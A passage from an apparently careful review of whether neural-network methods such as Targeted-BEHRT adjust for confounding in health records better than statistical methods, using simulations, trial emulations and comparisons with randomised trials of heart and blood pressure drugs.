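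They wanted one confounder that is present from birth and one that appears later in life. For ACE inhibitors and diuretics they chose sex, because men were 54% of patients starting an ACE inhibitor and 28% of those starting a diuretic. For angiotensin receptor blockers and calcium channel blockers they chose "cardiometabolic disease", meaning a record of heart failure, hypertension, ischaemic heart disease or diabetes.

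The simulated event then occurs with probability

σ(a × t + m × β × (λ + c))

Here t is 1 for one drug class and 0 for the other. The number λ is the share of patients with the same confounder value who received drug 1, so it links the outcome to prescribing. The number β sets the strength of the confounding, and a, m and c are constants. The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability.

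Suppose a study has equal numbers of men and women, and 60% of the women and 40% of the men take drug 1. Let a = 0.5, m = 1, c = −0.5 and β = 5. Under the formula, women have a 73% risk with drug 1 and 62% without it, and men have risks of 50% and 38%. The true relative risk is 1.23. A crude comparison gives 1.34, because the drug 1 group contains more women, who are at higher risk. Doubling β to 10 raises the crude figure to 1.41 and lowers the true one to 1.20. The true relative risk changes because β affects everyone's baseline risk, even though the drug's coefficient, a, stays the same.

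Rao and colleagues tested each confounder at three strengths, with β set to 1, 5 and 10 for sex and to 25, 50 and 75 for cardiometabolic disease. They also withheld the confounder from every method, so a method could adjust for sex, for example, only through related information elsewhere in the record. They justified withholding it on the grounds that real studies often lack some of the confounders.

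### The results

Rao gives the full estimates in the thesis. Those for the main methods were:

| Relative risk | Disease, β = 25 | β = 50 | β = 75 | Sex, β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2.207 | 2.727 | 3.178 | 1.465 | 1.926 | 2.154 |
| No adjustment | 2.532 | 3.251 | 3.883 | 1.456 | 1.823 | 1.979 |
| Logistic regression | 2.398 | 3.003 | 3.569 | 1.455 | 1.830 | 1.996 |
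| TARNet | 2.283 | 3.183 | 3.899 | 1.465 | 1.803 | 1.948 |
| Targeted-BEHRT | 2.263 | 2.753 | 3.227 | 1.470 | 1.854 | 2.132 |

At the strongest setting for cardiometabolic disease, logistic regression overestimated the relative risk by 12% and Targeted-BEHRT by under 2%. To rank the methods, Rao added up each one's absolute errors over the three strengths. The next table gives these sums for more of the methods, and how many of the six tests had a printed 95% interval that contained the true value. BART (Bayesian additive regression trees) is a statistical method that sums many small decision trees.

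| Method | Summed error, disease | Summed error, sex | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.55 | 0.287 | – |
| Logistic regression | 0.859 | 0.263 | 0 of 6 |
| Logistic regression with TMLE | 0.928 | 0.285 | 1 of 6 |
| BART | 0.890 | 0.282 | 0 of 6 |
| TARNet | 1.254 | 0.329 | 1 of 6 |
| TARNet with fill-in tasks | 0.410 | 0.247 | 6 of 6 |
| Dragonnet | 0.529 | 0.342 | 6 of 6 |
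| Dragonnet with CV-TMLE | 0.556 | 0.285 | 1 of 6 |
| Targeted-BEHRT | 0.131 | 0.100 | 4 of 6 |

Targeted-BEHRT had the smallest error for both confounders. It removed about 92% of the confounding error for cardiometabolic disease and about 65% for sex, compared with 45% and 8% for logistic regression.

Not all neural estimators were more accurate, however. For confounding by sex, plain TARNet and plain Dragonnet both did worse than no adjustment. TARNet's shortfall is small compared with the uncertainty in its estimates, so the safest reading is that it removed none of this confounding. For cardiometabolic disease, TARNet used the same Transformer as Targeted-BEHRT but also did worse than logistic regression, despite having far more of the record to work with.

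### Why the intervals are too narrow

Targeted-BEHRT's 95% intervals missed the true value in two of six tests. If the intervals were accurate and the tests independent, two or more misses would happen only about 3% of the time. The tests are not quite independent, because the three strengths for each confounder use the same patients. Logistic regression's intervals missed in all six tests. At the strongest setting for cardiometabolic disease, its interval ran from 3.50 to 3.64, while the true value was 3.178.

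Much of this comes from how the interval was calculated. Rao estimated the relative risk in each of the five folds and based the interval on how much the estimates differed. Five estimates give only a rough measure of spread. They are also more alike than the results of five separate studies would be, because any two models share three quarters of their training patients.

The spread between folds can't reveal an error that all the folds share. If a model lacks the information it needs to adjust for sex in every fold, all five estimates will be wrong by a similar amount and will agree closely. With half a million patients, an interval based on that spread can be very narrow and still be far from the true effect.

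At the strongest setting for sex, where the true relative risk was 2.154, plain Dragonnet's interval ran from 1.82 to 3.06. Adding CV-TMLE, the cross-validated correction, narrowed the interval to 1.85–2.09, which excludes the true value. The correction made the estimates steadier without removing the bias. Plain Dragonnet's perfect coverage is therefore due in large part to its wide intervals, and isn't a reason to prefer it.

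It is also unclear what the printed intervals are, because the caption to Rao's table labels them as both standard deviations and 95% confidence intervals. A standard deviation measures the spread of individual estimates, while a confidence interval describes the uncertainty in their average.

### Which parts of the network help

Rao and colleagues also ran an ablation study, comparing versions of the network with and without particular components. Adding the fill-in tasks to TARNet reduced the summed error, averaged over the two confounders, by 0.463. Adding the propensity head and CV-TMLE instead reduced it by 0.371, and adding all of these components reduced it by 0.676.

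All the networks, including plain TARNet, started from weights pre-trained on the larger CPRD dataset. The figure of 0.463 therefore measures the benefit of further fill-in training on the study patients. The comparison included no network without the large-scale pre-training, so the benefit of that pre-training remains unknown.

On average, the benefits of the fill-in tasks and of the propensity head with CV-TMLE overlap. Added separately to TARNet, they reduce the error by a total of 0.834, but together they reduce it by only 0.676. Rao describes the combined improvement as greater than the sum of its parts, based on removing components from the finished model. Removing the fill-in tasks raises the error by 0.305 and removing the propensity head and CV-TMLE raises it by 0.213, for a total of 0.518. But removing a component raises the error less when another component partly does the same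 job. In the sex tests, the combination did exceed the sum of the separate gains, reducing the error by 0.229 compared with 0.126.

CV-TMLE itself seems to improve accuracy only slightly. Rao reports that removing it from Dragonnet increased the average error by 0.077, but the estimates in the thesis imply an increase of only about 0.015. Nearly all of Dragonnet's advantage over TARNet in these tests came with the propensity head. CV-TMLE may contribute more in Targeted-BEHRT, which Rao did not test without it, and in smaller samples, where Rao and colleagues found it more useful.

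### One confounder and one formula

The simulated outcome depends only on the drug and the confounder. Because the confounder, either sex or cardiometabolic disease, takes only two values, the formula is exactly a logistic regression on the drug and the confounder. An analyst who was allowed to include sex in the model could therefore have specified it correctly with ordinary logistic regression. The networks' ability to fit complicated curves and interactions did not directly help them predict the outcome. The test measured how well each method could reconstruct a hidden yes-or-no variable from the rest of the record.

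For that task, the networks received up to 200 coded events per patient, while the statistical models received only the short list of disease and drug groups, plus age, smoking status, region and sex (except when sex was the hidden confounder). The coded events could include one that reveals a patient's sex, such as menopause or an enlarged prostate, whereas the statistical models' list contained only hints, such as osteoporosis.

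Rao and colleagues chose the disease and drug groups to make the comparison fairer, and the groups do resemble what an epidemiologist might pick by hand. But the results cannot separate the benefit of a neural network from the benefit of a longer list of variables, because Rao and colleagues did not test a regression that could use all the codes. They did try two penalised versions of logistic regression, which shrink the coefficients of unhelpful variables, but gave these models only the short list, and the models performed like ordinary logistic regression.

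The test also assumes that the hidden confounder affects many other entries in the medical record, as sex and diabetes do. A GP's impression that a patient looks frail may not affect any, in which case no method could recover it. A real study also has many confounders at once, some of which raise the estimate while others lower it.

The result may still be right. Recovering a poorly recorded confounder from related codes would be valuable in practice, and Targeted-BEHRT did it better than its rivals in six tests designed by its own developers. Rao writes that the model needs further testing, against both simulated truths and clinically established ones. *Systolic blood pressure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and cardiovascular risk*, a later clinical paper, omits that caution and describes the model as estimating relative risk "more accurately than other statistical and DL [deep learning]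 benchmark models".

### Networks that estimate the propensity score

Other research groups have compared neural networks with simpler methods for estimating the propensity score, which is one part of estimating a treatment effect. Their networks were smaller than Targeted-BEHRT, and their results were less favourable to neural networks.

In *High-throughput target trial emulation for Alzheimer's disease drug repurposing with real-world data*, Zang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) searched American health records and insurance claims for existing drugs that might lower the risk of Alzheimer's disease in people with mild cognitive impairment. For each drug, they designed 100 observational comparisons to imitate randomised trials. The health records, which came from Florida, had enough patients for 66 drugs, giving 6,600 comparisons.

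They estimated propensity scores with logistic regression, boosted decision trees and two neural networks, one of which reads a patient's history as a sequence. They then weighted the patients and checked 267 recorded characteristics for balance. A characteristic counted as balanced if the treated and untreated averages differed by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, and a comparison counted as balanced if at most 2% of the characteristics were unbalanced. Logistic regression left the fewest characteristics unbalanced and balanced the most comparisons.

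Part of the explanation is how researchers choose a model's settings. Machine-learning researchers usually pick the version that best predicts treatment in patients it has not seen. Zang and colleagues found that this gave poorer balance than picking the version that left the fewest characteristics unbalanced and using prediction only to break ties. An earlier study reported that the sequence-reading network balanced patients better than logistic regression, but its researchers had selected models using held-out patients alone. When Zang and colleagues chose every model for balance, the network's advantage disappeared.

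However, good balance doesn't guarantee an accurate effect estimate, as Zang and colleagues point out. Two groups can have the same average age but different numbers of very old patients. If risk rises steeply in very old age, the comparison will be biased. This study is therefore good evidence that the networks did not balance recorded averages better, but weaker evidence about which method would have come closest to the true effects.

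*Can supervised deep learning architecture outperform autoencoders in building propensity score models* (Karim, 2024) directly measured the error in the estimated treatment effect. Karim used records of 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter passed into the heart to measure its function. He kept 50 real characteristics and the real treatment decisions but simulated deaths from a deliberately awkward formula that included the cube of age and the cosine of a severity score. None of the propensity models received these transformed variables.

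Across 1,000 simulated datasets of 3,500 patients, logistic regression and an ordinary neural network trained to predict treatment both had almost no bias. The network's estimates varied slightly more, and it took 82 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for logistic regression. Both methods' intervals contained the true effect over 99% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. An autoencoder, which compresses the patients' characteristics without regard to treatment, gave estimates that varied about twice as much as those from logistic regression, and its intervals contained the true effect only 89% of the time.

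The study design may have hidden some differences between the methods. After matching patients on the propensity score, Karim adjusted for all 50 characteristics again in a model of the outcome, which could partly correct for a poor score. When only 5% of patients received the treatment, the neural networks were less biased than the other methods, but every method's estimates were very imprecise.

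In *Use of Machine Learning to Compare Disease Risk Scores and Propensity Scores*, Guo, Strauss and colleagues (2025) used entirely simulated data. Each dataset had 50 confounders, and they varied the sample size, the share of patients treated and whether the relationships were linear or included curves and interactions. Overall the machine learning methods performed similarly, with overlapping confidence intervals, and at least one of them usually matched or beat logistic regression.

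The neural network was seldom the most accurate method. In one of the hardest settings, with 10,000 patients, complicated relationships and 1% of patients treated, boosted trees had an average error of 1.39 times the true effect, compared with 1.60 for logistic regression and 2.35 for the network. When 5% of patients were treated, the network and logistic regression tied at 1.06. An error larger than the effect makes an estimate useless, so the ranking matters less here than the fact that all the methods failed.

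### Pre-trained networks for tables

The best recent evidence for neural networks comes from *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2026), which tested TabPFN and Mitra, two Transformers that other researchers had pre-trained on artificial tables of data. These networks can predict a missing column in a new table of patients without further training. Unlike the causal foundation models of Ma and colleagues, they don't output a treatment effect, so Weckstein and colleagues used them to predict treatment and outcome, then used a doubly robust estimator to combine the predictions into an effect estimate.

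They compared the networks with ordinary regression, random forests (averages of many decision trees) and several ensembles, which combine different models and give more weight to those that predict better. Two of the ensembles had performed best in earlier research on the same simulation.

The simulation had four confounders and came in two versions. In the simple version, the analyst saw the confounders themselves, and ordinary regression was the correct model. In the complex version, the analyst saw only distorted transformations of them, so a method had to learn the curves. With TMLE, cross-fitting and 1,200 patients, the results over 200 datasets included these:

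| Method | Bias, simple | Coverage, simple | Bias, complex | Coverage, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.9% | 96% | 30.2% | 5% |
| Random forest | 8.6% | 84% | 18.9% | 47% |
| Best ensemble in the complex version | 1.2% | 95% | 12.2% | 69% |
| TabPFN | 0.9% | 98% | 6.0% | 93% |
| Mitra | 1.1% | 96% | 3.2% | 94% |

Cross-fitting means predicting each patient's treatment and outcome with a model trained without that patient's data, as Targeted-BEHRT does with its five folds. The pre-trained networks were almost as accurate as the other methods in the simple version and clearly more accurate in the complex one. At 5,000 patients, bias fell below 2% for TabPFN but was still 8–10% for the ensembles and almost 30% for ordinary regression.

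Weckstein and colleagues calculated their intervals from how much individual patients' contributions to the estimate vary, which is the standard approach with TMLE and avoids relying on five folds. This approach doesn't correct bias either. In the complex version, the random forest's standard errors were about the right size (8% too large), but its intervals contained the true value less than half the time because they were centred on the wrong value. For the conventional methods, coverage tended to get worse as the sample grew because the intervals shrank faster than the bias did.

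The same simulation shows how judging methods by balance can mislead. When Weckstein and colleagues weighted patients by propensity scores from ordinary regression, the characteristics visible to the analyst looked well balanced, but the underlying confounders were still unbalanced and the estimated effect was badly biased. A balance check like the one in the Alzheimer's study could have rated that regression highly.

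A second set of simulations used the real characteristics of 4,802 mothers and children and generated treatments and outcomes in 44 ways. TabPFN with cross-fitting had the smallest typical error in all 35 designs where every kind of patient could receive either treatment. Its average bias was 0.8%, compared with 1.6% for the next best method.

Without cross-fitting, TabPFN memorised who had been treated and separated the two groups almost perfectly, even though treatment was hard to predict. The resulting extreme propensity scores raised the bias under TMLE to 2.7% and cut coverage to 58%.

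Several differences could explain why these networks outperformed simpler methods when those in the propensity score studies did not. Zang, Karim and Guo trained their networks from scratch, whereas TabPFN and Mitra are pre-trained. TabPFN's advantage was greatest in predicting the outcome, and Zang and Karim used their networks only to predict treatment. Guo's network also predicted the outcome, but only to produce a risk score for matching patients, as an alternative to the propensity score. In addition, the complex simulation was designed so that simple models would perform poorly, and it is not known how often clinical data are that complex. For the catheter patients' real outcomes, logistic regression and Karim's supervised network gave very similar results, which Karim took as a possible sign that the relationships were not complex.

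Weckstein and colleagues tested only continuous outcomes and differences in means, so their results don't directly cover relative risks for events such as death or cancer. They also used ordinary tables without dated sequences of codes. In every simulation, the analyst had enough information to remove all confounding. Real health records may lack that information, which is why *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure* (2026) compared estimates from Targeted-BEHRT and statistical methods with trial results.

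## Do they reproduce the results of randomised trials?

For real patients, the closest equivalent to a simulation's known answer is the result of a randomised trial. If researchers use medical records to estimate the same effect and their estimate matches the trial's, there is some reason to trust the method where no trial exists.

### Target trial emulation

The test is fair only if both studies are designed to answer the same question. In target trial emulation, researchers write the protocol of a real or hypothetical trial and follow it as closely as the records allow. NICE's *Methods for real-world studies of comparative effects* divides the protocol into seven parts: eligibility, treatments, assignment, follow-up, outcomes, the causal effect of interest and the analysis plan. Treatments in the records were not randomly assigned, so analysts must approximate random assignment by adjusting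 for confounders.

Much of the benefit of emulating a trial comes from getting the timing right. Suppose researchers follow heart failure patients from the day of diagnosis and count anyone who receives a certain drug within the next year as "treated". A patient who dies in the second month, before any prescription, counts as untreated, while one who starts the drug in the tenth month must have survived the first nine. The drug will therefore seem to prevent deaths even if it does nothing, an error known as immortal time bias. Trials avoid it by starting follow-up when patients are assigned to a treatment, and researchers emulating a trial apply the same rule.

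Including people who have already taken the drug for years causes a related problem, because anyone who died or stopped taking it soon after starting is missing from that group. NICE therefore generally prefers studies of new users.

Such mistakes are common. Hansford, McAuley and Cashin (2025), in *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions*, cite a sample of 200 observational drug studies published in 2022, of which 70% had at least one bias caused by the study's design. They distinguish these biases from confounding, which is inherent in data without randomisation. Careful design can prevent immortal time bias, but it doesn't change why doctors prescribed the drug.

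The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the NHS, still prefers randomised trials, but its real-world evidence framework (NICE, 2022) recommends the target trial approach for studies that cannot use randomisation. A September 2025 revision added tools for reporting such studies, according to Walker in *NICE updates real-world evidence framework to include new guidance on unstructured data*.

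In the same month, an international group published the TARGET statement, a 21-item checklist for reporting emulations. *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline* explains that authors must specify each part of the protocol, show how they matched it in their data, and state the assumptions behind a causal interpretation of the result. Lumbard (2025) announced in *Raising the bar for causal inference* that *PLOS Medicine* now asks for this in new submissions. The checklist makes a study easier to judge, but *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (2026) warns against using it to assess a study's quality or risk of bias.

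### How often emulations match their trials

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, compared 106 emulations from 49 studies with real trials. The correlation between the emulations' estimates and the trials' was 0.58, which Wang and colleagues class as moderate. In 84 of the 106 pairs (79%), the difference between the two results was small enough to be explained by chance. These figures include a July 2026 correction, which fixed errors in the extracted data and lowered the correlation from 0.59.

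Imprecise studies pass this test easily, so the 79% is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose a trial gives a relative risk of 0.80 and an emulation gives 1.10, each with a standard error of 0.15 on the logarithmic scale. They differ by 1.5 standard errors, which is below the cut-off of 1.96, so they count as agreeing even though the trial suggests benefit and the emulation suggests harm.

Wang and colleagues also divided each emulation's ratio by its trial's ratio. The average was 0.97, so emulations were not biased in one direction overall, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. The average was 0.91 for major cardiovascular events, where emulations found lower risks with treatment than the trials did, and 1.20 for respiratory outcomes, where they found higher risks.

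Agreement was better when the emulation resembled its trial more closely. Among 62 close emulations, the correlation was 0.83 and 87% of pairs agreed, compared with 68% of the other 44 pairs. A close emulation had a reasonable comparison group and a reliably recorded outcome, with at most a slight weakness in one of them. It also had none of four features that are hard to copy from records, such as treatment that starts in hospital or takes a long time to work. These criteria do not directly measure how strongly doctors' reasons for prescribing are related to the outcome, so a close emulation can still be severely confounded.

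The best-known project of this kind, RCT-DUPLICATE, used American insurance claims to emulate 32 carefully selected drug trials. The correlation between its estimates and the trial results was 0.82. However, *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure*, by Zhengxian Fan and colleagues, reports that only 56% of these emulations agreed with their trials, and that six of ten agreed in an earlier batch. Estimates can correlate with trial results and still often lead to a different conclusion about the drug.

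Published emulations may also make the method look more reliable than it is. Researchers usually know the trial's result before they start, and Fan and colleagues point out that journals may favour emulations that agree with it. Few teams have published an emulation before the trial's results came out. One prominent emulation that did so, of invasive treatment for older patients after a heart attack, differed from the trial's findings. Most emulations are never compared with a trial. Wang's team excluded 541 papers after reading them in full, usually because the paper emulated a hypothetical trial and so had no real result to check against.

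Only 12 of the 106 pairs used a doubly robust method and 11 relied mainly on electronic medical records or other routinely collected data, so the review provides little evidence about neural networks trained on GP records. Targeted-BEHRT has been compared directly with trial results twice, and only one of those comparisons was favourable.

### Blood pressure drugs and cancer

The favourable comparison is the case study for which the Oxford researchers built the model. Trials have generally found that blood pressure drugs do not affect the risk of cancer, so the relative risk for one class of drug against another should be 1.0. Rao and colleagues compared ACE inhibitors with each of the other four classes. About 7.4% of the patients who started on an ACE inhibitor developed cancer within five years. The rates in the other groups give these crude ratios:

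| ACE inhibitors compared with | Cancer in the other group | Crude relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Diuretics | 6.2% | 1.19 |
| Beta-blockers | 6.5% | 1.12 |
| Angiotensin receptor blockers | 7.8% | 0.95 |
| Calcium channel blockers | 8.0% | 0.92 |

After adjustment, Targeted-BEHRT's 95% interval included 1.0 in every comparison except the one with calcium channel blockers. Rao describes that estimate as close to 1.0, at less than 1.1, which suggests it was slightly above 1.0. If so, the adjustment moved the ratio from below the expected value of 1.0 to above it. Rao also notes that the trial evidence on calcium channel blockers and cancer is still conflicting, so this result could be a model error or a small real difference.

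Three successes out of four is encouraging, but the test was not a hard one. The crude ratios were already within 20% of the right answer, so there was little confounding to remove. A wide interval is also more likely to include 1.0, and a method that pulled every estimate towards 1.0 would have done well here. The published comparison compares Targeted-BEHRT only with the crude ratios, so it doesn't show whether logistic regression would have done equally well.

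The study's definition of cancer may also have made a null result more likely, because its code list includes some growths that are not cancers, such as moles and uterine fibroids. If a drug affected cancer but not these growths, counting them would pull the relative risk towards 1.0.

### Beta-blockers and digoxin in heart failure

A better test would have strong confounding and at least one treatment that works. Fan and colleagues provided such a test in July 2026. The results were unfavourable to Targeted-BEHRT, although the team included two people who helped to develop it, Rao and Kazem Rahimi.

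Fan and colleagues studied heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, in which the heart's main chamber pumps out an unusually small share of its blood with each beat. They chose two treatments with known effects on mortality. The positive control was beta-blockers, which had a ratio of 0.69 for death compared with placebo in a meta-analysis of trials, so a sound method should find a clear benefit. The negative control was digoxin, an old drug that strengthens and slows the heartbeat. Its ratio was 0.99 in its only major trial, so a sound method should find no effect.

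The records came from CPRD Aurum, linked to hospital admissions and death registrations. The researchers emulated a new trial every month from January 2010 to January 2015. To enter, patients needed a diagnosis of this type of heart failure, at least a year's registration with their practice and no prescription for the drug in the previous 12 months. Those who started the drug that month formed the treated group, and the rest, who continued with usual care, formed the control group. The outcome was death from any cause within two years.

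One patient could enter many of these trials. Someone who was eligible from January 2010 and first took a beta-blocker in June would be a control in the January to May trials and a treated patient in the June trial. The beta-blocker analysis had 8,076 entries in the treated group and 409,254 in the control group. The digoxin analysis had 4,377 treated entries and 1,673,826 control entries. The confidence intervals account for the same people appearing more than once.

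Fan and colleagues then adjusted for confounding in four ways. Three were statistical: propensity score matching, inverse probability weighting and TMLE. These used 39 variables that the researchers had chosen in advance, covering demographics, measurements, diseases and other medicines. Targeted-BEHRT instead read each patient's coded history up to the start of the trial. The results were:

| Method | Measure | Beta-blockers | Digoxin |
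|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | – | 0.69 (0.54–0.88) | 0.99 (0.91–1.07) |
| No adjustment | Hazard ratio | 1.13 (1.06–1.21) | 2.05 (1.92–2.20) |
| Matching | Hazard ratio | 1.03 (0.93–1.13) | 1.29 (1.17–1.43) |
| Weighting | Hazard ratio | 1.18 (1.08–1.28) | 2.30 (2.04–2.60) |
| TMLE | Relative risk | 1.06 (1.02–1.11) | 1.28 (1.25–1.30) |
| Targeted-BEHRT | Relative risk | 1.16 (1.03–1.28) | 1.44 (1.30–1.59) |

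No method reproduced either trial result. For beta-blockers, which save lives, matching found no clear effect and the other three methods suggested a slight increase in deaths. For digoxin, all four suggested substantial harm. None of the eight adjusted intervals overlaps the corresponding trial interval. The adjusted intervals are fairly narrow, so more patients of the same kind would not have solved the problem.

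The more elaborate methods did not do consistently better either. For both drugs, Targeted-BEHRT's estimate was further from the trial result than those from matching and TMLE. For beta-blockers, it was also slightly further than the unadjusted estimate, though the difference was well within the margin of error.

Some of the table's comparisons are between a hazard ratio and a relative risk. A hazard ratio compares death rates at any given moment among patients still alive, while a relative risk compares the shares who have died by the end of follow-up. When deaths are common, the hazard ratio is further from 1.0 than the relative risk. If 20% of untreated patients died within two years, a hazard ratio of 2.30 would correspond to a relative risk of about 2.0. This difference explains a little of the gap between weighting and TMLE, but it can't make a benefit look like harm, because both measures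 fall on the same side of 1.0 when hazards are proportional.

The methods also estimate effects in different groups of patients. Matching estimates the effect in people like those who received digoxin, 87% of whom had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Weighting estimates it in everyone who was eligible, most of whom did not have atrial fibrillation. When Fan and colleagues analysed patients with and without the condition separately, digoxin looked considerably more harmful in those without it, which may partly explain why weighting gave such a high figure. Fan and colleagues warn against ranking the methods by these results. The methods' shared failure is easier to interpret, because all eight estimates were wrong in the same direction.

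The estimates barely changed when the researchers excluded progressively more patients with extreme propensity scores, or when they trained the network with between five and 20 controls for each treated patient. Poor adherence is also unlikely to be the explanation, because the typical patient who started a beta-blocker had enough tablets for 85.5% of the days in the study.

The analysis kept patients in the group they started in, as trials do, and this probably weakened the estimates. A control who began taking a beta-blocker a few months later still counted as a control, which makes the two groups more alike and pulls the ratio towards 1.0. That could turn a true ratio of 0.69 into 0.8 or 0.9, but not into 1.16, and it can't explain why digoxin appeared harmful.

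Fan and colleagues conclude that important confounders were missing from the records and that the methods could not infer them from what was there.

### The heart failure simulation

The methods do much better in a simulation from the same paper. Fan and colleagues kept the real characteristics of the beta-blocker patients but generated the treatment and the deaths from formulas. Hypertension, diabetes, ischaemic heart disease, thyroid disorder and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) acted as confounders. The true ratio was 0.61 and a crude comparison gave 1.20, so the confounding was strong enough to make a very effective drug look harmful.

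The researchers then withheld one or two of the confounders from the statistical methods:

| Method | All five included | Thyroid disorder left out | Thyroid disorder and COPD left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| TMLE | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Targeted-BEHRT | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Matching gave 0.63 with all the confounders and 0.62 without thyroid disorder. Targeted-BEHRT's estimate was the same in all three scenarios because its input was always the full record, including the codes for thyroid disorder and COPD. The unchanged estimate therefore doesn't show that the model is robust to missing confounders.

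The simulation shows that Targeted-BEHRT can find and adjust for a recorded confounder that nobody has specified, but not how well it would work if a confounder were missing from the record. The earlier simulations by Rao and colleagues were stricter in this respect because they withheld the confounder's variable from the network as well.

The small differences in the first column are hard to interpret because Fan and colleagues compare both hazard ratios (from weighting and matching) and relative risks (from TMLE and the network) with a single true value. The two measures differ slightly for the same treatment, so an estimate of 0.64 or 0.66 may be closer to the truth than it looks.

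In the simulation, the methods removed strong confounding by recorded diseases in patients like these, so their failure with real prescriptions and deaths is unlikely to be due to a basic inability to handle such patients.

### Blood pressure in patients with diabetes or COPD

The Oxford group has also used Targeted-BEHRT to study a long-running dispute about blood pressure. In the general population, people with lower systolic pressure (the upper of the two numbers) have less heart disease and stroke. Among people who are already ill, many observational studies have instead found a J-shaped curve, in which the risk is lowest at around 130–139 mm Hg and rises below that. If low pressure itself caused the extra risk, doctors would have reason not to lower these patients' blood pressure too far.

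Illness may instead explain the curve. Heart disease and frailty can lower blood pressure, so the group with the lowest readings contains more people who are already at high risk. In *Systolic Blood Pressure and Cardiovascular Risk in Patients With Diabetes* (Rao, Li and colleagues, 2022), 15% of patients with pressures below 120 already had ischaemic heart disease, compared with 9% of those at 160 or above.

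That study followed 49,000 CPRD patients with diabetes, of whom 16,378 had a cardiovascular event. *Systolic blood pressure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and cardiovascular risk* did the same for 39,602 patients with COPD, who had 10,987 events. Each study averaged a patient's readings over a year and counted events after that. Targeted-BEHRT gave these relative risks:

| Systolic pressure (mm Hg) | Diabetes | COPD |
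|---|---|---|
| Below 120 | 1 (reference) | 0.99 (0.93–1.05) |
| 120–129 | 1.03 (0.97–1.10) | 1 (reference) |
| 130–139 | 1.05 (0.99–1.11) | 1.02 (0.97–1.07) |
| 140–149 | 1.08 (1.01–1.15) | 1.07 (1.01–1.12) |
| 150–159 | 1.12 (1.03–1.20) | 1.11 (1.05–1.17) |
| 160 or above | 1.19 (1.09–1.28) | 1.16 (1.10–1.22) |

The risk rises steadily with blood pressure in both groups. Logistic regression on the same patients gave a J-shaped curve in both groups, with the lowest risk at 130–139. Cox regression, which accounts for when events happen, gave the same pattern in the diabetes study.

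The two papers attribute this difference to the network's better adjustment for confounding. But their regressions adjusted for age, sex, smoking, weight, cholesterol and several diseases and medicines, and not for existing ischaemic heart disease, which was more common at low pressures and strongly predicts further heart trouble. The network's input included those diagnoses. A regression that included them might also have lost much of its J shape, so the comparison does not show that adjusting for the confounding required a neural network.

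For diabetes, trials can help decide which curve is right. The ACCORD trial of 2010 assigned 4,700 patients to a blood pressure target below 120 or below 140. Cardiovascular events were slightly less common with the lower target, at 8.8% against 10.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The results of a larger Chinese trial, BPROAD, came out in November 2024, almost two years after the Oxford study. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Blood Pressure Control Target in Diabetes* (2024), BPROAD assigned 12,821 patients to the same two targets, and after a year the median pressures were 118 and 135. Over five years, major cardiovascular events occurred at a rate of 1.65% a year in the intensive group and 2.09% in the standard group, a hazard ratio of 0.79 (0.69–0.90).

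BPROAD is a useful test because 135 lies in the range where the regressions had estimated the lowest risk, while 118 lies in the range where they had estimated that risk rises again. In the trial, patients did better at 118. Liu, Wang and Niu (2026), in *Intensive blood pressure control in type 2 diabetes*, found a similar result across nine trials with 34,260 patients, with a relative risk of 0.80 (0.73–0.89) for intensive treatment. *Efficacy and safety of intensive vs. standard blood pressure control*, a meta-analysis from September 2026, found a relative risk of 0.82 in people with diabetes, though it found no reduction in deaths from all causes.

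The network got the direction right, but a meta-analysis of individual trial participants had already suggested the same direction, as the diabetes paper acknowledges. The size of the difference matches less well. In the network's results, moving from 130–139 to below 120 corresponds to a relative risk of 0.95 (1/1.05), and the interval around the 1.05 includes no difference. BPROAD found a reduction about four times as large.

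The Oxford study measured how risk varies with people's existing blood pressure, whereas the trial measured the effect of lowering it. Rao and colleagues suggest that their patients' other illnesses and medicines weakened the association. Incomplete adjustment would also weaken it, because hidden illness among people with low pressure would still raise their apparent risk.

Trials have also not fully settled how low the target should be. Liu and colleagues found only one trial that directly compared targets of 120 and 130. Its relative risk of 0.82 favoured the lower target, but the interval ran from 0.65 to 1.05.

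There is hardly any evidence to check the COPD estimates against. *Interventions for the management of concomitant COPD and hypertension*, a 2025 systematic review, found three studies of treatment in patients with both conditions, and the longest lasted a year. According to the COPD paper, trials of blood pressure treatment in these patients are unlikely to appear soon. The paper's steady curve is plausible given the BPROAD results in diabetes, but no trial has confirmed it.

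### Is it easier to compare two drugs?

The cancer study compared people who started one drug with people who started another, while the heart failure study compared people who started a drug with people who didn't. NICE prefers comparisons between active treatments and calls it "very difficult" to emulate a placebo-controlled trial with observational data. The untreated group may include people who were too well to need the drug or too frail to tolerate it. Fan and colleagues list their reliance on placebo-controlled trials as a limitation for this reason.

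However, an active comparison does not guarantee agreement with a trial. All 32 emulations in the later RCT-DUPLICATE analysis compared new users of one treatment with new users of another, yet 44% did not agree with their trials by Fan's count. Doctors also have reasons for choosing one drug over another, as when they avoid beta-blockers in patients with COPD.

The two Oxford studies can't show how much the choice of comparison matters, because they also differ in their outcomes. A patient's cancer risk is unlikely to affect which blood pressure drug a GP chooses, but a doctor deciding whether to add digoxin considers how badly the heart is failing, which largely determines how long the patient will live. The unadjusted ratios for cancer ranged from 0.92 to 1.19, whereas the ratio for digoxin was 2.05. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to compare two heart failure drugs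 with death as the outcome and check the result against a trial.

Such a study would also answer a narrower question. The relative risk between two drugs is 1.0 if each prevents a fifth of deaths, but also if neither has any effect. That may be enough for a doctor choosing between the drugs, but it wouldn't help in deciding whether to treat at all.

### Are clinic patients too different from trial patients?

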